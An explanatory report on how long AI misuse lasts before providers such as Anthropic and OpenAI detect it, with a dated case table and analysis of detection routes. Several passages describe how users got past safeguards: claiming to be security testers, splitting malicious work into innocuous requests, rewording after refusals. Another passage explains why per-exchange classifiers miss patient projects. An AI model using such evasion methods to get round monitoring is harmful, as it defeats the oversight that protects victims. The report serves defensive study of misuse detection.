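# How long AI misuse goes on before providers discover it

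## What is detection lag, and where does the time go?

Detection lag is the time between a person's first use of an AI model for a harmful purpose and the point when the provider, the company running the model, recognises the activity as misuse. Providers include Anthropic, which runs Claude, and OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT. Their usage policies forbid fraud, hacking, covert propaganda and weapons development, among other things, and they use staff and software to look for customers who break these rules. Models refuse some of these customers within seconds, but others work with a model for weeks or months before anyone at the provider understands what they are doing.

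Detection lag resembles an older measure in computer security called "dwell time", the number of days an intruder spends inside a network before someone notices. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a yearly summary of the break-ins that the security firm Mandiant investigates, put the worldwide median at 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, and for North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities, the median was 122 days. Calculating such a figure requires an agreed start and end point, and for AI misuse there are several candidates for each.

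### Five dates

Onset is the first use of a provider's model for the harmful purpose. The first alert is the earliest signal that something may be wrong, such as an automatic flag, a spike in an account's activity or a message from an outsider. Discovery is when the provider recognises the activity as misuse, which can come much later because a flag alone doesn't establish misuse. Enforcement is the ban, block, warning or referral to the police. Public disclosure is the day the case is published. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a short description of how its investigators work, lists nearly the same sequence: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen, share. Recognition happens at some point during the investigation, so it is hard to give discovery an exact date.

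The onset of misuse is even harder to establish. It can come months after an account opens. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Russia-based freelancers who wrote software for a swarm of attack drones. They created their accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 but began the drone work only in mid-May. Onset can also come long after the wider scheme began, as with the North Korean job fraud that Anthropic (2025) found on Claude, which started before large language models came into use. And according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), people who misuse AI rarely keep to one platform and sometimes use more than one AI model, so the onset at one provider may fall in the middle of a project that began with another.

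An invented case shows how much the measured lag depends on which dates are chosen. On 2 March, a fraud ring starts using a model to write messages for a fake investment scheme. On 30 March, an automatic system flags one exchange and adds it to a queue. On 13 April, an analyst opens the flag, reads the surrounding messages and recognises the scheme. The provider bans the accounts on 15 April and publishes the case on 15 July.

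| Interval | From | To | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert delay | Onset | First alert | 28 days |
| Triage time | First alert | Discovery | 14 days |
| **Detection lag** | Onset | Discovery | 42 days |
| **Response time** | Discovery | Enforcement | 2 days |
| Handling time | First alert | Enforcement | 16 days |
| Duration of access | Onset | Enforcement | 44 days |
| Publication delay | Enforcement | Public disclosure | 91 days |
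| Total elapsed time | Onset | Public disclosure | 135 days |

Several of these intervals could be reported as "time to detect". A provider that counts from the first alert to the ban would report 16 days. One that counts from discovery to the ban would report two, and could truthfully add that it acted promptly. A newspaper reader who knows only when the fraud began and when the story came out would calculate 135. The detection lag is 42 days, and two-thirds of it passed before any alert. More analysts would have shortened the wait in the queue, but not the four weeks before the first alert.

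Deleting old records can also make misuse look shorter than it was. If the provider keeps its records for 30 days, the analyst on 13 April can trace the ring back only to 14 March, and will report in good faith that the misuse lasted 30 days. Kutscher describes the same problem in network security. Intruders using one piece of hidden software stayed for nearly 400 days, but victims usually kept logs for only 90 days, so they couldn't work out how the break-in had started.

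In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from organisations and extort them, and that it banned the accounts "as soon as we discovered this operation". That means the response time was about zero, but it doesn't tell us the detection lag, and by then the criminal had targeted at least 17 organisations. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, probably to help train a rival model. OpenAI dated the "earliest observed activity" to the first week of July 2026 and published on 30 September, about twelve weeks later. That period overstates the detection lag by including the time between discovery and publication, but it may also understate it by missing any activity before the earliest that OpenAI saw. Nobody outside the company can tell which error is larger.

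The delay between disruption and publication can also be long. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so some appeared in it about nine months after they were disrupted.

The dates also don't always follow the order of the table. Anthropic often removes accounts on Chinese proxy networks, which disguise where customers are, under its general measures against account abuse. Such a ban can come before anyone knows what the customer was using the model for.

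### Four routes to discovery

Providers come upon misuse in four main ways, and each has its own blind spots and its own typical delay.

**Classifiers during the exchange.** A classifier is an automatic system that scores exchanges for signs of prohibited use. If it runs during the conversation, it can intervene before the user has a complete answer. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers running at once, each looking for one type of harm. When one finds a likely violation, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. Anthropic found that the first generation of one such system cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts built to defeat a model's safety training, from 86% to 4.4%. But a classifier is built to detect the harms its makers had in mind, and it must use little computing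 power because it scans an enormous volume of text, most of it harmless. It also works only on the exchange itself, so it gives no information about what the user does with the answer afterwards. In two cases of toxin research, Anthropic's biological classifier let the work through largely unimpeded because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons, and these users were specialists working on new compounds that might become medicines.

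**Review of stored exchanges.** A provider can also search its records after conversations have ended, which is called retrospective detection. Because no user is waiting for a reply, it can use slower and stronger tools. Anthropic, for example, has paired its real-time classifiers with "more powerful offline classifiers" that look for jailbreaks and attempts at them. Staff can also return to old records with a new question. Anthropic recently reviewed 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The delay lasts at least until someone looks, and by then the user has already received the help. The provider can also search only what it has kept. Some customers have zero data retention, which means the provider does not store their prompts or the model's outputs and so cannot review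 them later.

**Aggregate analysis** groups and summarises many conversations so that staff can look for patterns without reading each one. Some misuse is visible only this way. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and a score for the single click cannot distinguish the two. Aggregate analysis can also find harms that nobody listed in advance. The system that Sumers and colleagues built flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions did not explicitly cover. However, a pattern has to build up before this method can detect it. A single short conversation leaves little for a summary to pick out, and a summary necessarily drops detail.

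**Investigation.** Unlike an automatic score, human analysts can link accounts, records and outside evidence to one actor and weigh context such as who the customer works for. They need a lead, either an alert from one of the automatic systems or a tip from outside the provider. Anthropic's investigation of a Russian propaganda operation around a radio station in the Central African Republic, for instance, began with a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner. An investigation can grow well beyond its first lead. In OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), an inquiry into some AI-generated social media posts led to a much broader operation built around a self-described expert institute. Analysts are slow, though, and they too lose sight of the activity when it leaves the platform. Anthropic loses its own view of an influence operation once the operation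 goes live, and its investigators then rely on public reporting, open-source research and data from other companies.

The detection routes support one another. An automatic flag may start an investigation, and the investigation may lead to a new classifier, as it did after the 2025 extortion case. The provider should then detect the next attempt at the same misuse sooner than it detected the first.

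### Why a blocked request shows at once and a patient project does not

When a user asks outright for something forbidden and a classifier blocks it, onset, first alert and enforcement all fall within the same few seconds, so that request has almost no lag. If the block leads to the discovery of wider use, the lag for that use has to be measured from its own onset. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. Anthropic's staff looked further and found a platform serving dozens of life-science researchers from regions where Claude is not on sale.

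Most people who misuse AI do not ask openly for harmful help, or soon learn not to. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a "meaningful share" of threat activity in a gray zone of requests that might be innocent or abusive depending on context, such as translating a text, modifying code or setting up a website. In the report's hacking cases, OpenAI's models consistently refused plainly malicious requests. The hackers instead asked for harmless-looking pieces of code, which they probably assembled elsewhere. Anthropic had the same difficulty with a Russian buyer who used Claude to get round European export controls. The work consisted of price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches, which Anthropic called "individually mundane".

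The lag depends on how likely each exchange is to set off an alert that leads promptly to discovery. If that chance is *p* for every exchange, the exchanges are independent, and the user has *n* of them a day, discovery takes 1/*p* exchanges on average, or about 1/(*pn*) days. To use invented numbers, a blatant request might have a *p* of 0.9 and be caught on the first or second attempt. Routine-looking code might have a *p* of 0.001, so a user who makes 20 requests a day would go on for about 50 days. The assumption of independence is generous to the provider, because if no single request in a project looks suspicious, a system that scores requests one at a time may be no closer to catching the project after a thousand requests than after one. A person or system has to consider the requests together, which is why OpenAI's investigators look at patterns of behaviour in preference to isolated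 exchanges.

How much a lag of 50 days matters depends on the kind of misuse. A campaign, like the invented fraud ring, does harm over many sessions, so every day of lag can add victims and even a late discovery may spare some. In one-shot misuse, a short period of help contributes to a single harmful event, so the lag should be compared with the lead time, which is the time from onset to harm. Detection after 50 days would be early for a plot that needs a year of preparation but useless for one that needs a week.

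## How long did misuse last in the cases providers have disclosed?

In the cases where Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed how long someone misused their models, the misuse lasted from several weeks to nine months. They have not disclosed the duration in most cases. Their reports describe in detail what a group did with Claude or ChatGPT but often omit when it started, so outsiders have to estimate the duration from whatever other dates are available.

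The table below covers 17 cases. Anthropic disclosed 12 of them, three in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025), one in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), and eight in the September 2026 report that described the drone freelancers. The other five, which OpenAI disclosed in 2026, are influence operations, meaning covert attempts to sway public opinion. Two are in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, two are in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, and one is the supposed expert institute that OpenAI exposed in August.

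A date is "stated" if the provider gives it, and "bounded" if other dates only set the earliest or latest it could be. The GTG numbers are Anthropic's labels for the groups it tracks.

| Case | Onset | Discovery | Ban | Disclosure | Length of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking of Vietnamese targets | By about November 2024 (bounded) | By August 2025 (bounded) | No ban mentioned | Anthropic, August 2025 | Nine months (stated) |
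| Ransomware seller, GTG-5004 | Unknown | By August 2025 (bounded) | By August 2025 (bounded) | Anthropic, August 2025 | Unknown |
| Data extortion, GTG-2002 | Unknown | June 2025 (stated) | On discovery (stated) | Anthropic, August 2025 | Unknown, perhaps a month or more |
| Chinese espionage, GTG-1002 | Unknown | Mid-September 2025 (stated) | Over the next ten days (stated) | Anthropic, 13 November 2025 | Several days at least |
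| Fake news sites, GTG-54002 | By 11 September 2025 (bounded) | Unclear | December 2025 to August 2026 (bounded) | Anthropic, September 2026 | At least 81 days |
| Russian state media, GTG-24015 | Perhaps by 28 September 2025 (bounded) | By August 2026 (bounded) | December 2025 to August 2026 (bounded) | Anthropic, September 2026 | Perhaps at least 64 days |
| Search for software flaws, GTG-10007 | Unknown | By August 2026 (bounded) | December 2025 to August 2026 (bounded) | Anthropic, September 2026 | At least a month |
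| French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029 | By spring 2026 (bounded) | By August 2026 (bounded) | By August 2026 (bounded) | Anthropic, September 2026 | A month (stated) |
| Bird flu research | By May 2026 (bounded) | May 2026 (stated) | By August 2026 (bounded) | Anthropic, September 2026 | Several weeks (stated) |
| Drone swarm, GTG-27005 | Mid-May 2026 (stated) | By August 2026 (bounded) | By August 2026 (bounded) | Anthropic, September 2026 | At most three and a half months |
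| Malaysian election platform, GTG-84005 | Unknown | By August 2026 (bounded) | By August 2026 (bounded) | Anthropic, September 2026 | Unknown |
| Social media surveillance, GTG-54009 | Unknown | By June 2026 (bounded) | June 2026 (stated) | Anthropic, September 2026 | Unknown |
| "Data Center Bandwagon" | Unknown | By June 2026 (bounded) | By June 2026 (bounded) | OpenAI, 10 June 2026 | Unknown |
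| "Tech and Tariffs" | Unknown | By June 2026 (bounded) | By June 2026 (bounded) | OpenAI, 10 June 2026 | Unknown |
| International Burke Institute | Unknown | By August 2026 (bounded) | By August 2026 (bounded) | OpenAI, 25 August 2026 | Unknown |
| "Dark Clark" | Campaign active by May 2026 | By October 2026 (bounded) | By October 2026 (bounded) | OpenAI, 8 October 2026 | Unknown |
| "Bogus Bylines" | Campaign active in 2026 | By October 2026 (bounded) | By October 2026 (bounded) | OpenAI, 8 October 2026 | Unknown |

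No row has a stated time for both the onset and the discovery of the misuse, so the table contains no exact detection lag. The last column gives the duration of access, from onset to ban. Any maximum in that column is also a maximum for the lag, but a minimum isn't necessarily a minimum for the lag, because the provider may have recognised the misuse some time before it banned the account.

### Discoveries with a date and no known start

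In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected GTG-1002, a hacking group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had set up Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to break into computer networks with little human help. It targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful. Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them and notified the affected organisations. Anthropic disclosed the case on 13 November.

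The ten days in this account began when Anthropic detected the hackers' activity, so they are response time and include none of the period in which the group worked unnoticed. However, Anthropic "detected" the operation first and then investigated its nature and scope. If the September detection was only a first alert, Anthropic may have recognised what it was dealing with a little later, and a small part of the ten days would belong to the detection lag.

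The full report doesn't date the group's first use of Claude. The hackers got round Claude's safety training by claiming to work for legitimate security firms testing their clients' defences, which according to Anthropic let them "fly under the radar for long enough to launch their campaign". The sustained nature of the attack eventually led to their detection. Claude had also kept track of its progress across sessions spanning several days. So the misuse probably lasted at least a few days before Anthropic discovered it, and nothing in the report rules out weeks or months.

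A few days is a long time in an attack this automated. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and breaking in, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In another, Claude took two to six hours to copy a database and sort the contents by their intelligence value, with five to twenty minutes of human attention. At the slow end of all these ranges, a break-in followed by a theft takes about ten and a half hours. Ten days would be enough for more than 20 of these in a row if nobody banned any accounts. GTG-1002 also ran several operations in parallel.

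Anthropic also didn't say when the misuse began in the extortion case from August 2025. The criminal used Claude Code to scan thousands of entry points to company networks, steal passwords, copy data and decide on ransom demands, which ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. Anthropic counted at least 17 targeted organisations "in just the last month", including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies.

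In its November report on GTG-1002, Anthropic mentions that it identified the extortion case in June 2025. Since it banned the accounts on discovery, the "last month" presumably ended in June rather than August, when the case became public. The criminal may have started only weeks before Anthropic noticed, or Anthropic may have counted only the victims from the final month of a longer operation. Either way, the lag was long relative to the crime, since the ransom notes gave victims 48 to 72 hours to pay.

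### Nine months in Vietnam

The longest misuse in the table is a Chinese hacker's use of Claude against Vietnam, which Anthropic describes as "a 9-month campaign". Claude wrote tools for scanning Vietnamese networks, helped to crack passwords and planned how to move from one compromised machine to the next. It assisted with 12 of the 14 kinds of activity in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do. The hacker appears to have got into major telecommunications companies, government databases and agricultural management systems.

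The report gives no calendar dates, but it came out in August 2025, so a nine-month campaign must have begun by about November 2024, or earlier if it ended well before publication.

It is less clear how much of the nine months was detection lag. Anthropic's analysts found the hacker by searching on their own initiative, and after "extensive analysis" the company added monitoring and passed intelligence to the authorities. Unlike in most of its cases, Anthropic mentions no ban. Investigators sometimes watch an intruder to learn more, and if Anthropic did so here, some of the nine months came after discovery. If it found the hacker only at the end, the lag was close to nine months. That would be more than twice the median of 122 days that Mandiant reported for espionage break-ins in 2025, although comparing the longest case in one collection with the median of another is hardly fair.

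Two of the 2026 cases also have a stated length. The French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for political reasons) attacked European parties and media for a month. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, which Anthropic discovered in May. In both cases, as in the Vietnam campaign, the length covers only what Anthropic could see on its own platform.

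### Working out limits from partial dates

Anthropic rarely says when it banned an account. But every ban in its September 2026 report should fall between December 2025 and August 2026, the period the report covers. For the surveillance cases, the period is narrower, from January to July 2026. Combined with one other date, these periods are sometimes enough to set a limit on how long the misuse lasted.

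When the start date is known, the latest possible ban date gives a maximum for how long the misuse lasted. The drone freelancers began their weapons work in mid-May 2026 and Anthropic had stopped them by the end of August, so the misuse lasted at most 108 days, or about three and a half months. Anthropic discovered the misuse before the ban, so detection took less time than that. There is no firm minimum, but by the time Anthropic stopped them, the freelancers had trained a system to recognise targets in combat footage and loaded some of their software onto real circuit boards, so they had probably been working for some weeks.

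This limit depends on Anthropic having dated the start of the weapons work separately from the opening of the accounts, which were months older. The freelancers used eight of their nine known accounts only for ordinary jobs. Counting from the opening of the first account could give a duration of eight months or more, most of it legitimate programming.

If the onset is unknown but evidence shows misuse on a certain day, the calculation gives a minimum duration instead. One example is GTG-54002, a fake news network run by LKM Company, a French advertising agency. LKM ran about 70 websites that looked like independent local newspapers, matching accounts on X, and more than 250 other accounts that posted comments. It used Claude to write articles and to rewrite real ones with a political slant that depended on who was paying. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

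The agency registered the websites within ten weeks in mid-2025 and created most of the commenting accounts in June and July. On 11 September, its sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another. It seems likely that Claude wrote these articles. If so, the agency had access for at least 81 days, because Anthropic banned it no earlier than 1 December. It could have had access for up to about 15 months if it was already using Claude when it registered the first sites and Anthropic banned it only at the end of August 2026.

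How much of this was detection lag depends on how one reads Anthropic's statement that it "detected signs of coordinated inauthentic behavior on September 11, 2025", when the articles appeared. Its staff may have noticed the articles that day. The detection lag would then be about three months at most, counting from June, but Anthropic would have taken at least 81 days to ban the account, which is slow for a company that usually reports quick bans. Alternatively, investigators may have looked back later and found that the earliest clear sign of coordination dated from 11 September. In that case the response may have been quick, and the detection lag could be anything up to the full 15 months.

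The second reading seems more likely, because Anthropic found the account through "ongoing investigations" in the region, and investigators who reconstruct a network often look for the moment when its parts first acted together. The ban came after at least 81 days and thousands of articles, so neither reading fits easily with Anthropic's statement that it disrupted the operation "early", unless "early" refers to the size of the audience. The ban was early in that sense, because most of the articles had attracted few real readers.

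The evidence for a similar calculation is weaker in the Russian state media case. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn local news and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. The editor also spread false claims about Moldova's president before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025. If Claude helped with those claims, the editor had access for at least 64 days before the earliest possible ban. Anthropic implies that Claude helped with them but doesn't say so, and the editor could have started using Claude after the election.

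GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking hackers, had Claude search continuously for unknown flaws in network equipment. One of these automated searches produced more than a dozen possible flaws "in a single month", so the misuse lasted at least that long.

### Dates that belong to the campaign and not to the model

Many reports include dates that look like the start of the misuse but aren't. Outsiders can often date a campaign from public traces, such as the day someone registered a website or opened a social media account. But the prompts stay with the provider, so only the provider can date the use of its model, which may have begun months before or after the campaign.

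GTG-5004, a British-based seller, offered ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. The first advertisement dates from 17 January 2025. Anthropic judged that the seller couldn't have built the software without AI, so some model had probably helped before that day. But that model may not have been Claude, and the seller kept adding features afterwards, so Claude could have been involved from before the first sale or only in the later versions.

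A Turkish technology company used Claude to build a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia, with about a thousand fake accounts and profiles of voters in all 222 constituencies. The platform included a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse, whose address the company registered on 10 May 2026. Anthropic had stopped the operation by the end of August, less than four months later. Unlike the similar calculation for the drone freelancers, this doesn't give a maximum for how long the misuse lasted, because the company may have spent any amount of time building the rest of the platform with Claude before it registered the site.

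Anthropic's disclosure of the surveillance case GTG-54009 dates the end of the misuse but not its start. Anthropic banned the account in June 2026 and linked it to S2T, a commercial intelligence company. The journalism network Forbidden Stories had described an S2T surveillance product as early as February 2023. Anthropic says it caught the work on Claude at the pilot stage, which suggests a fairly recent start, but a pilot can last a long time.

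All five influence operations that OpenAI disclosed have this problem. In "Tech and Tariffs", people who were probably in China used ChatGPT to write comments and draw cartoons that criticised American trade and technology policy. A connected group of accounts on X spread false claims that ChatGPT had exposed their data. OpenAI writes that it identified these X accounts "beginning in late 2025", more than five months before it published the case on 10 June 2026. This is as ambiguous as Anthropic's sentence about 11 September, since late 2025 could be when OpenAI noticed the accounts or when they started posting. Neither date would show when the misuse of ChatGPT began, because none of these accounts appeared to have posted text from ChatGPT, although they did repost and promote accounts that had.

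The June report doesn't give even this kind of date for its other Chinese operation, "Data Center Bandwagon". The operators posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. They asked ChatGPT for comic strips based on a regional newspaper's story about the prices that power companies pay to reserve electricity supply. A reader who found the story could work out the earliest possible date for that request, but not for the operation's first request.

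The International Burke Institute's operators registered its website in February 2025, eighteen months before OpenAI published the case. The site seems to have been empty for about the first eight months, since Fortune (2026) searched archived copies and found nothing published before October 2025. OpenAI examined 36 articles dated from September 2025 to May 2026 and found that the institute had copied 34 of them from elsewhere. The operators may have backdated the September articles, or the archive may have missed them.

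The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the articles, not to write the articles themselves. They can hardly have promoted articles that didn't exist yet, so the promotion probably began in September 2025 or later, less than a year before OpenAI's report of 25 August 2026. But one operator also used ChatGPT to write posts for a German-language Telegram channel that criticised Ukraine and the EU, and that work could have started earlier.

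"Dark Clark", which OpenAI disclosed on 8 October 2026, was a Russian operation in Latin America built around a false research centre. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write internal reports to an unknown superior. They claimed to have used a fake email address in the name of a regional education authority in May 2026. By that account, the campaign had begun by May at the latest, but the operators may have started using ChatGPT long before then, or only afterwards to write up what they had done.

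The Iranian operation "Bogus Bylines", disclosed on the same day, placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented Western journalists. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the operation posted more after the war between the United States and Iran began that year. This too indicates when the propaganda appeared, but not when the operation sent its first prompt.

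### Why a "two-week window" is not a lag

Some reports give an exact number of days that doesn't measure how long the misuse went undetected. GTG-15001, a Chinese app studio, used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to write the messages sent by the invented people on them. Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these personas in conversation with at least 25,000 real users "over a two-week window in April 2026", during which Claude produced about 2.36 million messages.

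The two weeks are the period Anthropic chose for counting the traffic, and the fraud may have lasted longer. By the time that period began, the studio had already built its apps, recruited real people to make video calls and set up a system for paying them. Its use of Claude, and so the lag before discovery, must have begun earlier, and the use may have continued after the period ended.

The figures for distillation, in which a rival laboratory trains its own model on Claude's answers, are also counts over a given period and don't show how long the activity lasted. For the Chinese company Zhipu, Anthropic gives one count over ten days in June 2026 and another over 17 days in June and July. The count for DeepSeek covers 14 days in July, and the count for Xiaomi covers 20 days in March and April.

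How long a stolen password or key works can mislead in the same way. Suspected members of the criminal group ShinyHunters used one customer's stolen key to Claude for roughly three weeks, but that period covers only one key, and they had others.

The amount of output also doesn't show how long the misuse lasted. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news with a program that always requested 15 headlines and three full stories at a time. Anthropic found at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or 100 batches. The program could have requested those in an afternoon, or at one batch a day over more than three months.

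### The range, and why there is no average

One disclosed case has a lag of practically zero, but it doesn't belong in the range because nobody used the model for a harmful purpose, so there was no start of misuse to measure from. On 22 October 2024, North Korean hackers who spread malware through fake job interviews opened four Claude accounts. Anthropic's automatic checks banned two of them at once, and the hackers abandoned the others without sending a prompt. Anthropic reported the episode ten months later, in August 2025.

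Of the 17 cases in the table, only the drone swarm has a stated start. Three more have a stated length, from which the start can be roughly estimated: several weeks for the bird flu research, a month for the hacktivist and nine months for the Vietnam campaign. The drone work lasted less than three and a half months. Anthropic disclosed all four of these cases, and no others have a usable start. The minimum lengths for the fake news network and the search for software flaws are compatible with this range, but the fake news network could also have lasted longer than the Vietnam campaign.

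Four cases are too few for a meaningful average, and their figures aren't quite comparable. One is a maximum, and the other three are lengths of use that may include time after discovery. The Vietnam campaign lasted longer than the other three put together, so any average would depend mostly on whether it included that campaign. All four are also cases that a provider caught and decided to publish.

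## Who discovers AI misuse, the provider or outsiders?

When providers say how they discovered misuse, they credit their own staff and systems more often than outside tips. In 35 cases that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2025 and 2026, the company credits its own work nine times and an outsider six times. It doesn't say how the other 20 cases began.

How long misuse goes undetected depends partly on who discovers it. A provider's systems can detect a scheme while the user is still preparing it. Outsiders usually can't notice it until there is something to see, such as a published article, a victim or a break-in.

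### Counting the stated sources

The influence operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report are the easiest to sort by who discovered them, because the company says how it found all nine. It attributes the discovery of the Malaysian election platform (GTG-84005) and the Russian state media accounts (GTG-24015) to "internal detections", presumably automatic systems. It attributes five more to investigations by its own staff: LKM's fake news sites, the fake news program in Bangladesh, three accounts tied to Iranian propaganda institutions, a network linked to the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK, and a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood that Anthropic traced to officials of the United Arab Emirates. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to the radio station in the Central African Republic (GTG-04001), and a tip from OpenAI led it to an operation in Kenya (GTG-54004).

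OpenAI names a source less often. In February 2025, it gave a source for two of eight cases. A tip from Meta exposed a scam that charged people to collect wages from fake jobs, and an unnamed industry partner pointed to hackers who may have worked for North Korea. In June 2025, OpenAI gave a source for two of ten cases. Meta supplied the lead for "Uncle Spam", a Chinese operation that took both sides in American political arguments, and OpenAI used its own "scaled cyber abuse detection process" to find the developer of ScopeCreep, malware disguised as a tool for video gamers. In February 2026, OpenAI credited Meta with the lead for one of seven cases, a Russian operation in Africa called "No Bell". OpenAI's own inquiry led to the International Burke Institute case.

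| Report | Cases | Provider's own work | Outside tip | No source given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026 (influence operations only) | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| OpenAI, February 2025 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 35 | 9 | 6 | 20 |

Outsiders discovered the misuse in 40% of the 15 cases with a stated source. Their share across all 35 cases is probably lower, because a company has reason to thank a partner for a tip and less reason to mention that its routine monitoring worked. The overall share would be 17% if the provider made all 20 of the unexplained discoveries itself, and 74% if they all came from outside tips.

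Anthropic's nine cases avoid this problem, but they are too few for a precise estimate. Two in nine is 22%, and even if the nine were a random sample of influence operations on Claude, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 60%. They aren't random, because Anthropic picked them as notable and novel.

The balance also seems to depend on the type of misuse. Anthropic says internal investigations found four of the six weapons cases in the same report, and it mentions no tip in the other two. Governments, UN panels and outside investigators have traditionally uncovered weapons programmes from public sources and recovered hardware, by which time someone has already built the weapon. A provider may learn of the work much sooner. One group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for missiles and test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the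 engineers were using Claude again to try to work out why. Few outsiders could have learned this so quickly, although Anthropic doesn't say whether any of its staff noticed at the time.

### What a provider can see

The Malaysian election platform left much clearer evidence on Claude than on social media. Its developers used Claude Code to build control panels for the fake accounts on X. The software gave each account a warm-up period of behaving like a real person's account, and regularly changed the technical details that might have exposed it as fake. An operator could set how many artificial views a politician's account should receive, and one request was for a million views for the sitting prime minister.

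A user of X would have seen only the accounts and view counts, which the developers had designed to look genuine. On Claude, the code and requests made the purpose plain. Claude refused several requests and identified one document as material for political defamation. The developers then negotiated milder wording and carried on. Anthropic doesn't say which signal led its systems to the account. The refusals are an obvious candidate, but that is a guess. Anthropic then used web addresses and other identifiers from the account to trace the rest of the operation.

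Even so, the platform was already running when it was discovered. The fake accounts existed, and one control panel recorded millions of views and likes for a senior official. Anthropic couldn't verify those figures, which come from the developers' own software, and found no sign that the material had spread to real communities.

A provider can also notice that one person is working on projects that look unrelated to outsiders. Researchers had described two Iranian propaganda operations, IUVM and STORM-2035, as separate. OpenAI found someone using a single ChatGPT account to write for both. The user seems to have reworded the articles before publishing them, so anyone comparing the published texts might have missed the connection.

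A provider can have evidence of misuse without noticing it. In mid-October 2025, a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the campaign went ahead without it. Posts with the campaign's hashtag began to appear in late October, and at the end of the month the user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report. OpenAI therefore had a written plan in its records before the first post appeared publicly, but it doesn't say whether anyone on its staff read the plan in time.

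### What outsiders can see

In the Central African Republic operation, a Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital, used Claude to produce daily scripts and social media posts for the station Radio Lengo Songo, along with job descriptions and staff contracts. According to Anthropic, most of the content could have passed for the work of an ordinary local journalist.

An outside project, All Eyes on Wagner, had reported that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force, created and funded the station in 2017. A tip from the project and a partner organisation, INPACT, prompted Anthropic to start an internal review, and their reporting independently confirmed who was involved. Anthropic then connected the user to Politology, a Wagner propaganda branch that Russia's foreign intelligence service is thought to have taken over in late 2023.

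Anthropic might have found this case without the tip, because the signs of misuse were strong. The contracts required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and the user forged documents from the defence ministry and the gendarmerie. Claude objected to the political criteria in a scheme for scoring the station's staff, and it refused to name real people as militants. Yet this is one of only two cases in the group whose discovery Anthropic credits to outsiders. Anthropic later built automatic detections for this kind of behaviour.

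By the time Anthropic removed the account, the station was broadcasting the material every day. Anthropic rated the operation four, the highest of the eight ratings it gave, on the one-to-six Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation has spread. Researchers are more likely to notice an operation that has reached an audience, so their tips will tend to concern operations that have already done some harm.

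"No Bell" fits this pattern. The ChatGPT user wrote long articles about African politics, mostly from English prompts, with occasional instructions in Russian from a manager. Much of that could be legitimate, if slanted, journalism. Meta had better evidence of deception, because several Facebook pages that posed as African news outlets had administrators in Russia or Ukraine. One of them, "Kenya Watchtower", had previously been called "Farmtown5". A lead from Meta brought OpenAI to the account, but by the time OpenAI banned it, African news websites had published the articles, many under the name of an academic who doesn't appear to exist. OpenAI also rated this operation at the low end of category four.

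Victims are sometimes best placed to notice misuse. In the dating app fraud of April 2026, the instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion service, and Anthropic found that no single exchange revealed the deception or how the apps made money. A customer who kept paying for messages and never met anyone had more evidence of fraud. The studio's software tracked which customers had begun to suspect that they were talking to a bot. Anthropic doesn't say how it found the studio.

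### Tips from one company to another

A tip from another AI company can come earlier than one from researchers, because that company also sees the preparation. In the Kenyan case, OpenAI told Anthropic about "recidivist activity", meaning that users it had removed were returning to its platform. Anthropic then looked for coordinated accounts in Kenya and found one person using Claude to write tweets in batches of exactly 50. The tweets praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices and claimed that the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election.

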